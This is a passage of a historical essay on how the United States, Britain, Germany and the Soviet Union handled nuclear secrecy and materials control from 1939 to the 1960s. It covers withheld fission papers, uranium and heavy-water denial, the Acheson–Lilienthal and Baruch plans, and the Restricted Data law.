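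In the German case, the dates make the connection less certain. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, write that the Göttingen letter led to a meeting of experts on 24 April, while Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April. If the earlier date is right, the second French paper had been out for only two days, and the letter had already passed through a ministry. The first French paper would then be the more likely cause, and it was in print before Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose withholding publication. Harteck also had his own motive for writing, which he described after the war as the lack of support for scientific research at the time.

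A French agreement to keep quiet might still have gained some time. Weart points out that the neutron experiments needed ingenuity and a powerful source of radioactivity, and that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing them, although both believed everyone was. If both had withheld the number, German physicists might have waited months for it. The French would have had to keep quiet only until September, when scientists in the warring countries stopped publishing on fission anyway. But after the March paper everyone knew what to measure, so a delay of years seems unlikely.

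Any such delay would have been to research, not directly to bombs. MIRI's summary of Grace's findings goes too far in saying that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Germany started a small research programme. The British bomb project got going only in 1940, after Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need far less material than anyone had supposed. They reported this to the government in a secret memorandum. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, call the lack of an equivalent memorandum in Germany the greatest obstacle to a German bomb programme. The Frisch-Peierls calculation may therefore have been the most valuable fission result that anyone withheld, and Szilard's campaign played no part in keeping it secret.

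### The graphite finding

Historians have paid most attention to Anderson and Fermi's unpublished finding of spring 1940 that graphite would make a good moderator. German physicists tested graphite some months later, concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart writes that if the Americans had published, "the course of World War II might conceivably have been changed". Weart's claim holds only if the Germans rejected graphite by mistake and an American paper would have corrected them.

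Some evidence suggests that a paper would not have corrected the Germans. Soviet physicists published an accurate assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and as Ord notes, the Germans apparently did not notice it. That is not conclusive, because a paper by Fermi would have been much harder to overlook.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2025), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, argue that there was no decisive mistake to correct. The story of a mistake comes largely from Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme. After the war he blamed Walther Bothe's experiment of January 1941, saying that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled it. Park and colleagues translated thirteen documents, most of them secret wartime reports, simulated the experiment on a computer, and found no sign that air gaps had affected it. Bothe's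 result was somewhat too high because he used an inaccurate constant, but Fermi used the same one. The German graphite was too impure for a practical reactor, so Bothe was right to reject it, even though he did not know what was wrong with it.

Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen identified the impurity a few months later. The army office in charge of the programme circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's results directly. The army knew of them, and in its February 1942 review it acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer graphite was impractical. By then Germany was short of the coke used to make graphite, because its steelworks needed it, and the army would support only work that promised results in the foreseeable future. Park and colleagues conclude that choosing heavy water was reasonable under those conditions.

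The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite. They succeeded after physicists came across an unusually pure raw material from the American oil industry in the winter of 1941–42 and the government gave graphite the highest wartime priority. Even if German physicists had read in 1940 that graphite would work, they would still have had no suitable material to build with.

Publication could, however, have changed what German physicists looked for. Heisenberg had estimated in 1939 how strongly pure carbon absorbs neutrons, and the American measurement matched his estimate, though Park and colleagues think the match was almost certainly due to experimental error. If Fermi and Anderson had published in June 1940, the journal would probably have reached Berlin by late summer. Bothe could then have compared his own result with Heisenberg's estimate and Fermi's measurement, and he would have had good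 reason to suspect his sample. The search for purer graphite might have started a year or so before the army settled the question.

A German effort to make purer graphite would have started at a bad time, because Germany's imports of the American raw material had stopped in January 1940. In 1947 a manager at Siemens, which had made Bothe's graphite, told Heisenberg that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Park and colleagues suspect he meant a process that would not have removed the impurity that mattered. A small quantity would also not have been enough for a reactor.

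In 2023, Popp and de Klerk used the same Siemens correspondence to argue that the rejection of graphite was scientifically unconvincing and cost Germany two years. Three years later, Popp and colleagues accepted the new findings and called the decision correct. They date it to May 1940, in which case an American paper would have come too late to influence it. But they also say that the army relied on Bothe's measurement, which he made in January 1941, so May 1940 is probably too early for the final decision.

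Weart's claim is therefore much weaker than it was in 1976. The new findings also suggest that a shortage of suitable graphite better explains why Germany depended on heavy water. Ord, like many earlier writers, attributes this dependence to a faulty measurement.

Withholding the graphite result also misled allies. British scientists, too, had measured graphite wrongly, and they favoured heavy water until the Americans told them of their error. This probably did little harm, since Britain did not build a large reactor during the war, but a result kept out of the journals does not reach allies unless someone tells them.

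Szilard's own withheld paper of February 1940, which contained detailed reactor calculations, gets less attention than the graphite result but may have mattered more. Physicists in France, Germany and the Soviet Union had also worked out that a reactor should be possible with the right moderator, but Szilard had found an efficient way of arranging the uranium inside it. According to Ord, the Soviets had considered only a less efficient arrangement and concluded that no reactor would work without enriched uranium, which explains why they made no use of their own graphite result. When spies reported in 1943 that the Americans and British were building reactors with unenriched uranium, Soviet physicists found the better arrangement almost immediately. The Germans used less efficient arrangements for most of the war. If Szilard's paper would have revealed his arrangement, withholding it may have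 delayed the Soviet programme more than withholding the graphite result delayed the German one.

### The idea of a plutonium bomb

Weart describes Louis Turner's withheld paper of May 1940 as the prescription for the easiest route to a bomb, and thinks it could have been an essential clue for the Germans and others. But within a year, both Germany and Britain had the idea.

| Country | When its scientists knew that a reactor could make a new bomb material | How they learned it |
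|---|---|---|
| United States | May 1940 | Turner's prediction, which Szilard persuaded him to withhold |
| Germany | July or August 1940 | Their own theory, corrected by a published American paper |
| Britain | Early 1941 | Their own theory |
| Soviet Union | March 1943 | Spying |

The German discovery was only partly independent. In the summer of 1940 Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg's, predicted that neptunium would serve as an explosive. He was nearly right, but neptunium decays too quickly. McMillan and Abelson's June 1940 paper pointed to its long-lived decay product, plutonium. Popp and de Klerk write that the journal reached Berlin by July or August and that German scientists then saw which element they would need.

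Ord thinks the countries that would have gained most from the neptunium paper did not notice it at the time, which is true of the Soviet Union but apparently not of Germany. Withholding Turner's paper therefore kept his idea from Germany for a few weeks at most, and perhaps not at all, since the *Physical Review* would have needed time to print it and ship it to Europe. Turner saw a way to get energy from the bulk of natural uranium, but unlike Szilard, he did not realise that chemists could separate the new element far more easily than anyone could enrich uranium.

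The idea of using plutonium in a bomb made very little difference in Germany. The army's review of February 1942 drew on some 140 secret reports, but none on plutonium. Studying the element required a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and Germany had no suitable one of its own until 1944. Popp and colleagues estimate that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach but that it might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an all-out project by about the middle of 1940. German physicists got the idea at about that time but did nothing with it.

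The Soviet Union, which had not been the main target of the secrecy, took much longer to learn the secret. Publishing Turner's paper probably would not have changed this, since Soviet physicists overlooked McMillan and Abelson's paper on neptunium, and their government gave nuclear research a low priority after the German invasion in 1941. But Turner's paper could still have helped them later. Once spies had brought plutonium to their attention, Soviet scientists went back to McMillan and Abelson's paper and learned more from it, but they could not consult Turner's because it had been withheld.

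### What rivals inferred from the missing papers

A halt in publication can also reveal that research has become secret. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, helped discover in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, and he expected physicists abroad to respond. Early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched the foreign journals in a university library. He found no response and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start work on a bomb.

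Ord does not name Flerov and dates the inference to 1940, when he says the Soviets noticed that prominent physicists and chemists were disappearing from the journals. The later date of 1942 fits the American record better, because Breit's review of papers began only in June 1940. A Soviet reader that year would have seen at most a few months of silence. Someone may have remarked on it that early, but much more was missing from the journals by 1942.

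Before Flerov wrote, Stalin's government already had better evidence of foreign bomb programmes than missing papers. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, in which a British government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. By early 1942 several sources had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on one. Ord says the Soviets expanded their programme in 1942, but it is hard to know how much Flerov's letter contributed.

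Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided this side effect. In principle they could have kept the same people publishing on harmless subjects, which is roughly what happened in Germany, though not as a deception. Popp and colleagues count some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war. In Britain, Peierls went through several years of these journals and concluded that Germany had no crash programme. Soviet scientists reached a similar conclusion from a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg edited.

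They were right but could not be sure. When two of Heisenberg's co-workers published a paper on uranium in 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory designing the American bomb, warned that the two might be pretending to know so little. Journals can reveal a good deal about whether a rival is working hard on something, but no cautious government would cancel a weapons programme on that evidence.

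Deleting a passage from a published document can reveal more than never including it. The first release of Smyth's official history in August 1945 contained a sentence about a reactor problem that officials had meant to keep secret, and they removed it from the next version. Soviet readers compared the two versions sentence by sentence and realised from the deletion that the problem must be important.

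### What spying did to the secrets

Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who helped Britain assess the enemy's physics papers, also passed British and later American secrets to the Soviet Union. He was probably the source of the news about plutonium in March 1943. That spring an unidentified physicist passed on 237 abstracts and summaries from the secret American literature. A publication hold naturally leads to a secret literature because researchers still need to read one another's papers. In 1944 Kurchatov noted that his latest batch of intelligence ran to about 3,000 pages.

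Ord reports a common estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two years, mainly because the Soviets learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than from Smyth's report in August 1945. By his account, the plutonium secret lasted less than three years after Turner's letter, and would have lasted a little over five without spies. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite wartime security.

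In September 1945, Vannevar Bush advised President Truman on whether to share atomic science with the Soviet Union. According to Wellerstein's interview with Grace, Bush argued that the United States could not keep scientific secrets from Russia without also keeping them from most American scientists. He also argued that Russia would still get much of the benefit of American research through spies, while America would get little from Russia's.

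German spying seems to have achieved little, so German scientists generally knew only what they read in journals or worked out themselves. Withholding the fission results could therefore have slowed Germany for the whole war, if it had been trying hard to build a bomb.

### The historians' verdicts

Weart judges that the 1939 attempt to withhold results failed disastrously but that the 1940 censorship was worthwhile, since "late may be far better than never". He cites two papers as evidence, one on graphite and one on plutonium. But publishing the graphite paper would probably not have given Germany a reactor, and German scientists had the idea in the plutonium paper by the end of the summer anyway.

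According to MIRI's summary, Grace concluded that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation" but may have made little difference, because Germany fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Both can be true. Suppose that in 1940 there was a one in ten chance that Germany would mount a serious bomb project, and that withholding the results would have delayed such a project by a year. The average delay would then be about five weeks, even though there was a nine in ten chance of no delay at all. Someone who did not know what Germany would do could reasonably have thought withholding the results was worthwhile.

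Ord gives Szilard more credit. He thinks withholding the graphite result probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water, although he adds in a note that the Soviet publication makes this uncertain. He also thinks Turner's paper would have moved other countries towards plutonium. But he finds the atomic scientists' efforts to steer events were "not obviously creating good effects overall". Wellerstein, who values the self-censorship mainly for the institutions it left behind, told Grace that it also got physicists thinking about weapons. He offers no opinion on whether it slowed Germany. If the self-censorship did make American physicists take bombs more seriously, it may have sped up the American programme more than it slowed any other.

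According to Popp and de Klerk, the German scientists held back deliberately. If so, a few more American papers would hardly have mattered. In the spring of 1940 Harteck asked for all the available uranium for an early reactor experiment and received only a small amount. Heisenberg later admitted that he had opposed the experiment. In 1942 the armaments minister, Albert Speer, offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, but Heisenberg declined, citing lack of experience. Nobody in the programme seriously studied how a bomb would work. Heisenberg said after the war, "We had to avoid being committed to making a big effort". Popp and de Klerk argue that so many oddities, all of which caused delay, cannot be a coincidence.

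This argument is weaker than it looks, because a small academic project whose sponsors expected no weapon before the end of the war would have many of the same oddities, and Heisenberg had good reason to describe his failure as restraint. Popp and de Klerk also listed the rejection of graphite as an oddity, but they have since accepted an ordinary explanation for it. In 2026 Popp and colleagues still held that the Germans never tried to build a bomb, but they treated claims about the scientists' motives as speculation. They also reported the opposing view of the historian Mark Walker, who thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had.

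On either view, Germany's lack of a bomb was not due to its physicists missing Turner's paper or Fermi's. The best remaining argument for the hold is that publication could have helped physicists persuade officials. The French papers of 1939 had their effect largely because physicists used them to get their governments' attention. In the summer of 1940, papers by Fermi and Szilard showing that a reactor would probably work could have given Harteck a much stronger case for money and uranium, at about the only time when a German bomb project might have succeeded. But Germany had just defeated France in six weeks, and its leaders saw no need for a weapon that would take years to build.

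## Controlling uranium and heavy water before the routes to a bomb were clear

German physicists could work out for themselves an idea that the Americans had withheld, but they could not obtain uranium ore that way. Denying a rival material also takes less foresight than withholding papers. If every route to a bomb seems likely to need uranium, a government can try to buy up or guard the supply before it knows which route will work.

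According to the encyclopedia article *Einstein–Szilard letter*, Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner first planned, in the summer of 1939, to warn Belgium, because its colony in the Congo had the best uranium ore. They approached Albert Einstein because he knew the Belgian royal family. The letter Einstein signed in August went to President Roosevelt instead. In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that the United States had only poor ore, that Canada and the former Czechoslovakia had some good ore, and that the Congo was the most important source. He asked the government to secure a supply for itself, but did not ask it to keep the ore from Germany.

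German troops overran Belgium in May 1940, and Germany's wartime stock came to include uranium from the Congo. According to Ord, only the Soviet Union and Japan were seriously short of uranium during the war.

Refusing to sell a material can also reveal why a government wants it. Einstein told Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines, and he took this as a sign that German officials knew about the research. In early 1943 a Soviet purchasing agent ordered uranium compounds from American firms, and officials at first refused. According to Oleynikov (2000), *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had the order approved because a refusal would have given the Soviets a hint about the American programme, and because he hoped to trace the shipment to their laboratory.

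### Buying up the world's ore

In June 1944 the American and British governments created the Combined Development Trust, with Groves as chairman, to buy uranium and thorium around the world. According to the encyclopedia article *Manhattan Project feed materials program*, Groves put $37.5 million into a special account exempt from the usual audits, and the Trust bought a large quantity of Congo ore in its first year. The Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes his goal as controlling the world market as well as supplying the Manhattan Project. With Germany close to defeat, the Soviet Union was the obvious country to keep the ore from.

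Ord puts the Trust's share of the world's high-grade ore at about 90% by the end of the war. Groves (1945) gave a higher figure in a secret letter that December, but also some much lower ones, depending on which ore he counted.

| Uranium counted | Share held by the Trust's group of countries | Who held the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Current output of countries already mining it | 97% | Not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits that someone could develop soon | 60%, in South Africa | Sweden |
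| Large low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, at any cost | 35%, in the United States and India | The Soviet Union and Argentina |

Groves wrote that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. He thought Soviet ore was far inferior and that the Soviets probably could not use it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". It was a bad assumption that cost would limit Stalin as it would a mining company, because he wanted a bomb and had prison labour to mine the ore.

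In public Groves was more confident. War on the Rocks quotes a June 1948 article in which he wrote that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb in less than ten years even if the Americans had sent it complete blueprints on the day of victory over Japan. He was thinking mainly of industry, not ore. One uranium enrichment plant had taken 12,000 construction drawings, and he thought the Soviets had too little precision industry and too few skilled workers and scientists to copy such plants. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the war ended.

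### Why the forecasts failed

The CIA's analysts relied more heavily on the ore in their estimates. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), they had very little evidence in October 1946, when they expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable, and they repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test. Their first guess was better than the later ones, partly because they became more confident that the ore shortage and Western export restrictions were slowing the Soviet program.

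The analysts also had evidence that should have led them to raise their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves. In the winter of 1946–47 a chemical engineer reported that a plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was sending the Soviet Union about 30 tons a month of a purified metal used in producing uranium. The United States made three to five tons of it a year. The analysts calculated that the Soviets could be using the metal to produce far more uranium than the estimated reserves allowed. They kept the estimate and concluded that the Soviet programme was going badly.

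The estimate came from geological surveys made before the war. The analysts were mostly scientists, and Steury suggests that they may have trusted such data more than reports from spies. Another CIA scientist of the time blamed the mistake on hubris. In either case, the analysts judged evidence about the uranium supply by whether it fit their belief that uranium was scarce.

The analysts were right that Soviet ore was poor. According to Steury, Americans called ore high-grade if it was at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with only 1 or 2%. The Soviets could still get uranium from such ore, but it was expensive. *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021) reports that before the war Soviet uranium cost ten times as much to extract as any other metal, and the government saw little reason to pay for it. In 1944 the secret police took over the mines and put prisoners to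 work in them.

The Soviets also acquired substantial deposits that the Trust could not buy, in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany. Mellor credits these with ending the shortage. Einstein had mentioned the Czech ore in 1939. In his letter of December 1945, Groves discussed Sweden, Argentina, Brazil and Manchuria, but not Czechoslovakia or eastern Germany, although the Red Army had reached both by then. According to Steury, the Soviets were also mining usable ore in the Urals by 1946, but Western analysts had no direct evidence of it.

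The Soviets found their most useful supply of uranium in German warehouses. In May 1945 their main atomic laboratory had about seven tons of uranium oxide, and two of its physicists, Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin, went to Germany to look for more. They learned that a German company had moved a large amount of uranium to a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had about ten Neustadts, and in the last one they visited they found more than 100 tons in barrels at a leather tannery. Soviet teams brought home about 300 tons of uranium compounds in all, including the stock of a uranium factory north of Berlin. Some of Germany's uranium had come from the Congo, so the Soviets may well have started their programme partly with the ore that Szilard had wanted Belgium to guard.

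The forecasters left out other kinds of help. Soviet scientists had spies' reports, captured German specialists, the published American history of the project and, as Steury points out, the certainty that a bomb would work. None of this removed the need for uranium, but it made the American programme a poor guide to how long everything else would take.

### How much delay the shortage caused

Kurchatov thought the German uranium had saved the Soviet programme a year. This is probably the best available evidence of what a tighter blockade could have achieved. If the Americans had reached it first, the Soviet test might have come in 1950 instead of 1949. The delay might have been less than a full year, since ore was already coming from Czechoslovakia and eastern Germany, and a greater shortage would have given Stalin a reason to open those mines faster.

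It is harder to say how much the Trust itself contributed. Much of the shortage had other causes. Mellor describes decades in which Soviet geologists could not get money to look for uranium because it had no practical use, and did not have enough uranium to find a use for it. They had still found no promising deposits when Germany invaded in June 1941. The Trust delayed the Soviet programme only if it stopped the Soviets from buying ore abroad, and Belgium might well have refused to sell to them anyway. The Trust may have added months to the delay, but there is no good evidence that it added years.

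The shortage seems to have limited the number of Soviet bombs for longer than it delayed the first one. Mellor writes that the Soviet Union found a rich and secure uranium source of its own only in 1963, in Siberia, and that it could not match the American arsenal until that mine was producing. A country needs much less ore for one bomb than for thousands, so denying a bulk material is better at keeping a rival's arsenal small than at preventing a first success, and is not much help when a single success could be catastrophic.

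Uranium therefore met only half the definition of a chokepoint, because outsiders could not deny it for long to a large country willing to pay any price for it.

### Heavy water and the rival's choice of route

Heavy water was nearly the opposite case. Only one kind of reactor needed it, but an outsider could keep others from getting it. Before the war a single plant, at Vemork in Norway, made almost all of the world's supply. A German company had been trying to buy the plant's stock, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team wanted it for their own reactor research. In March 1940 French agents persuaded the plant's owners to hand over the entire stock and flew it out of the country. Germany invaded Norway the next month and captured the plant, but not the heavy water. When France fell in June, Joliot-Curie's colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski took it to England.

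The Germans got the plant running and expanded it. Norwegian commandos trained in Britain blew up its heavy water equipment in February 1943, and American bombers attacked the plant that November. In February 1944, saboteurs sank a ferry with civilians on board that was carrying much of the remaining heavy water towards Germany.

These operations could hurt the German programme only because it was using heavy water. The Americans and the Soviets built their first large reactors with graphite, so a raid on their heavy water would have made hardly any difference. Germany could not easily switch to graphite because it had none pure enough.

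The French could not have known this in March 1940, because the Germans had not yet rejected graphite. They were making a bet, but it took little effort and risked little, because the stock was small and in one place, and they had a use for it. The saboteurs of 1943 knew much more because they could see that Germany was expanding the plant, which was better evidence that it depended on heavy water than any theory of what a reactor needs.

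A government can exploit a rival's dependence on a material, whether heavy water or AI chips, only if it knows which method the rival has chosen and acts before the rival can change it. Denying the material may itself prompt the rival to switch, because a programme that keeps losing its heavy water has good reason to reconsider graphite.

The raids made it harder for Germany to build a working reactor, and Germany never built one. It is much less clear that they prevented any harm, because the German programme was small and by 1943 had almost no chance of producing a bomb before the war ended. The Allies could not be sure of that, so the raids may still have been a sensible precaution.

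### An authority that would look for new routes

After the war, American officials considered how to control atomic energy, given that other countries would eventually learn to make bombs and might find new ways to do it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the problem to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist among them. They published their answer, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in March 1946.

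In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) unanimously rejected the obvious plan of banning atomic weapons and sending inspectors to check. Most of the steps towards a power station are also steps towards a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge what a plant's owners intended. One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The work would be so dreary and resented that good scientists would not do it.

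They also argued that inspectors cannot "look intelligently for a factory" if they have never heard of the principle it works on, and that an agency that only inspects will fall behind the science, while anyone trying to evade inspection has every reason to stay ahead. The argument applies to any technology whose production routes are not all known.

They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would do the dangerous work itself. It would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors that made plutonium. Only the Authority would be allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do less dangerous work, such as running small research reactors, under licence from the Authority and with material leased from it.

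Allowing only the Authority to mine uranium would make violations much easier to recognise. When countries may mine it for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds a mine has to work out what the ore is for. Under the Authority's monopoly, any other mine would be a violation, whatever its owners said the ore was for. The same would be true of enrichment plants and large reactors.

The plan depended on uranium, and Barnard and colleagues admitted that control would be vastly harder if someone could soon get atomic energy from clay or iron, as one official had reportedly predicted. They argued that this would not happen, because by 1946 physicists understood atomic nuclei well enough to explain why uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. In 1939, people could say only that the known experiments used uranium. The plan also covered thorium, because anyone who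 had some uranium could use thorium to make more bomb material.

They were less accurate about fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun. They wrote that nobody would be able to maintain such reactions on Earth for the foreseeable future. They were right about power stations, but the United States exploded a fusion device in 1952. Uranium remained a chokepoint because the device needed a fission bomb to set it off.

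The Authority would also look for ways its own rules might fail. Its geologists would keep surveying the world for ore and studying how to extract uranium from poor sources, the question the CIA later got wrong. Its scientists would work at the forefront of research so that they would be the first to know if another material became dangerous and the Authority could extend its controls. Barnard and colleagues expected the line between safe and dangerous work to keep moving, and thought no agency deserved confidence unless it could redraw that line.

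The American enrichment plants were hard to hide because they were enormous and used huge amounts of power. Barnard and colleagues thought enrichment would probably always need such plants but warned that this was "not a law of nature". The centrifuge, which the wartime teams had abandoned, later proved about 50 times more efficient than the other methods, according to Ord. An agency with its own enrichment research would have had a good chance of anticipating this, while one that only inspected known kinds of plant would probably have learned of it from somebody else.

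But research that finds dangerous routes in order to guard them also makes them available. The Authority's international staff would have known more about making bombs than anyone else, and some would eventually have taken that knowledge home. Barnard and colleagues accepted that it would become widespread. They relied on spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others would have warning and similar facilities of their own. Countries could still have built bombs under the plan, but a race to build them would have started in the open and on fairly equal terms.

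The United States would also have had to reveal secrets before it knew whether the plan would work. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, estimated that the information needed for negotiations might shorten a rival's five-year programme by up to a year. The committee seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could build a bomb in five years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than three and a half years after that estimate.

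### The Baruch Plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch kept the international authority but added sanctions for countries that broke the rules and removed the Security Council veto over those sanctions (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Under his plan, the United States would start destroying its bombs only after the system was in place. Barnard and colleagues had left the timing to negotiation, and Acheson's committee had stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs at the start.

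The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Andrei Gromyko presented a counterproposal that reversed the order, so that countries would give up their bombs first and set up controls afterwards. The Americans refused because they would have had no way to check that nobody was building bombs in secret, which the Soviet Union was in fact doing. Negotiations stalled, and the UN commission stopped work in 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) dates the commission's formal dissolution to 1952.

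Hatz reports several explanations for the plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, blame growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, domestic politics and too much secrecy. Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement".

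Baruch's changes made agreement less likely, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in that plan, but it required them to let foreign geologists survey their territory and an international body run their mines. Soviet leaders resisted even ordinary inspections for decades afterward.

By the 1950s prospectors had found so much uranium that owning every mine was no longer practical. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects plants that countries own themselves, which is close to the arrangement Barnard and colleagues thought could not work. The IAEA has done better than they expected, but its task is more limited because it was never meant to disarm the countries that already had bombs. It has also had failures of the kind they feared. Summerscales notes that India and Pakistan both received help with peaceful nuclear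 technology under American programmes of the period and later built weapons.

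## Laws and treaties that cover methods not yet discovered

The United States passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in August of that year, while the United Nations was debating who should own the world's uranium. The Act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category of secret information called Restricted Data, which also covered future discoveries.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made fissionable material a government monopoly and also controlled knowledge, which was new. Shapin (2021), in *Loose Talk*, a review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, writes that the Act guarded knowledge rather than material, but this overlooks the monopoly. Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power. The only exception was data that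 the Commission decided it could publish without harming national security.

An official must decide to classify an ordinary secret, but Restricted Data needs no such decision. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that anything fitting the definition belongs to the category from the moment it originates, which is why people call it "born classified". The government can only take information out of the category. Even a person working alone from published books could produce Restricted Data, and without a security clearance would have no right to keep it. The Atomic Energy Act forbids passing the idea on to unauthorised people, but it does not forbid having it.

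The Act also required anyone who discovered something useful for making fissionable material or atomic weapons to send the Commission a complete description within 60 days, unless they had already described it in a patent application. In theory, this addressed the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants' worry about unfamiliar methods, at least within the United States, because officials would hear of a new principle from the person who discovered it.

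### Why Congress made the category so broad

The first draft of the law, Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945, was narrower. It tried to separate basic science from technical information, according to a history by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, printed with the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Scientists could freely publish basic science, which meant results, but the Commission could restrict technical information, which meant the processes for achieving them. McMahon's committee dropped the distinction as unworkable by April 1946. News of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States had by then made its members more cautious.

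McMahon's line between basic science and technical information would not have helped much in 1940. The Berkeley paper on neptunium was basic science by almost any standard, yet it pointed German physicists to a second bomb material. Congress avoided the problem by restricting everything and letting the Atomic Energy Commission decide, topic by topic, what to release. Wellerstein told D'Agostino (2021) that probably about three people wrote and checked the Restricted Data clause.

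The Act's penalties, which ranged up to death, applied only to people who meant to injure the United States or help another country, or who had reason to believe their disclosure would do so. Had the Act been in force in 1940, the unsuspecting Berkeley researchers would probably have committed no crime by publishing, even though their paper contained Restricted Data.

### The Smyth Report

A year earlier, officials had tried to draw the line by publishing what was safe. General Groves commissioned Henry Smyth's official history of the bomb project before the first test, and the government released it days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Bernstein, in *Secrets*, says Groves wanted an account of how the project had spent so much money. The history also showed what could be discussed openly, since anything Smyth had left out was still secret. Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) quotes Wellerstein's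 remark that "disclosure could be a form of control as well". According to Shapin, officials judged that everything in the history was already common knowledge among specialists, would soon come out anyway, or was not essential to a country trying to build a bomb.

Drawing the line this way lets officials tell thousands of people what they may discuss without describing what is secret. Smyth wrote much about the difficulty of producing the materials but, as Bernstein notes, nothing about implosion, one of the two ways of setting off a bomb. But the officials were too confident about what was inessential, since the book disclosed plutonium. Readers could also look for what it left out, as the Soviets did.

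A published boundary also does not account for later discoveries, so the Commission had to keep moving it, and did so slowly. In August 1948 it opened mathematics, instruments and most of physics and biology, but withheld anything that involved fission, weapons or the heaviest elements. This effectively stopped all open work on uranium, plutonium and reactors. In 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build power stations, so it rewrote the Act to let the Commission release data that posed no "undue risk", but left the definition of Restricted Data nearly unchanged.

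### When private researchers produced secrets

The gas centrifuge, which the wartime teams had abandoned, was the first serious test of whether the law covered new methods. By 1960 engineers in Western Europe had improved it, and several American companies wanted to work on it. The Commission feared that centrifuges would make enrichment possible in small, cheap plants that were easy to hide. The law's definition already included any way of producing fissionable material, so the Commission did not need new legislation. In 1961 it extended its rules on access to cover the companies' centrifuge research, whether or not they wanted to see government data.

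The Atomic Energy Commission's lawyers were not sure that Congress had meant to cover private work. The Attorney General thought in 1947 that it had, but suggested adding the words "whatever the source of origin" to remove doubt, which Congress never did. When the Commission drafted a general rule on private Restricted Data in 1964, a Justice Department lawyer objected that Congress would surely have said so if it had intended anything so drastic. The New York City Bar Association called the legal basis "fragile" and the rule unconstitutional. The Commission revised the rule several times and abandoned it in 1969.

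It managed without one, mostly by asking.

| Date | Work done outside the government | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | An article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe for *Scientific American* | The magazine cut several sentences at the Commission's request and destroyed 3,000 printed copies |
| Mid-to-late 1960s | Research on centrifuges by four companies | The Commission asked them to stop, and they did |
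| From 1969 | Research on laser fusion by Keith Brueckner and KMS Industries | The Commission told Brueckner that his patent applications contained classified ideas; they later reached a compromise |
| 2001 | A laser method of enriching uranium | The Secretary of Energy formally ruled that it was Restricted Data |

Brueckner had independently arrived at ideas that weapons scientists already had. Because their work was classified, he could argue that he had been first.

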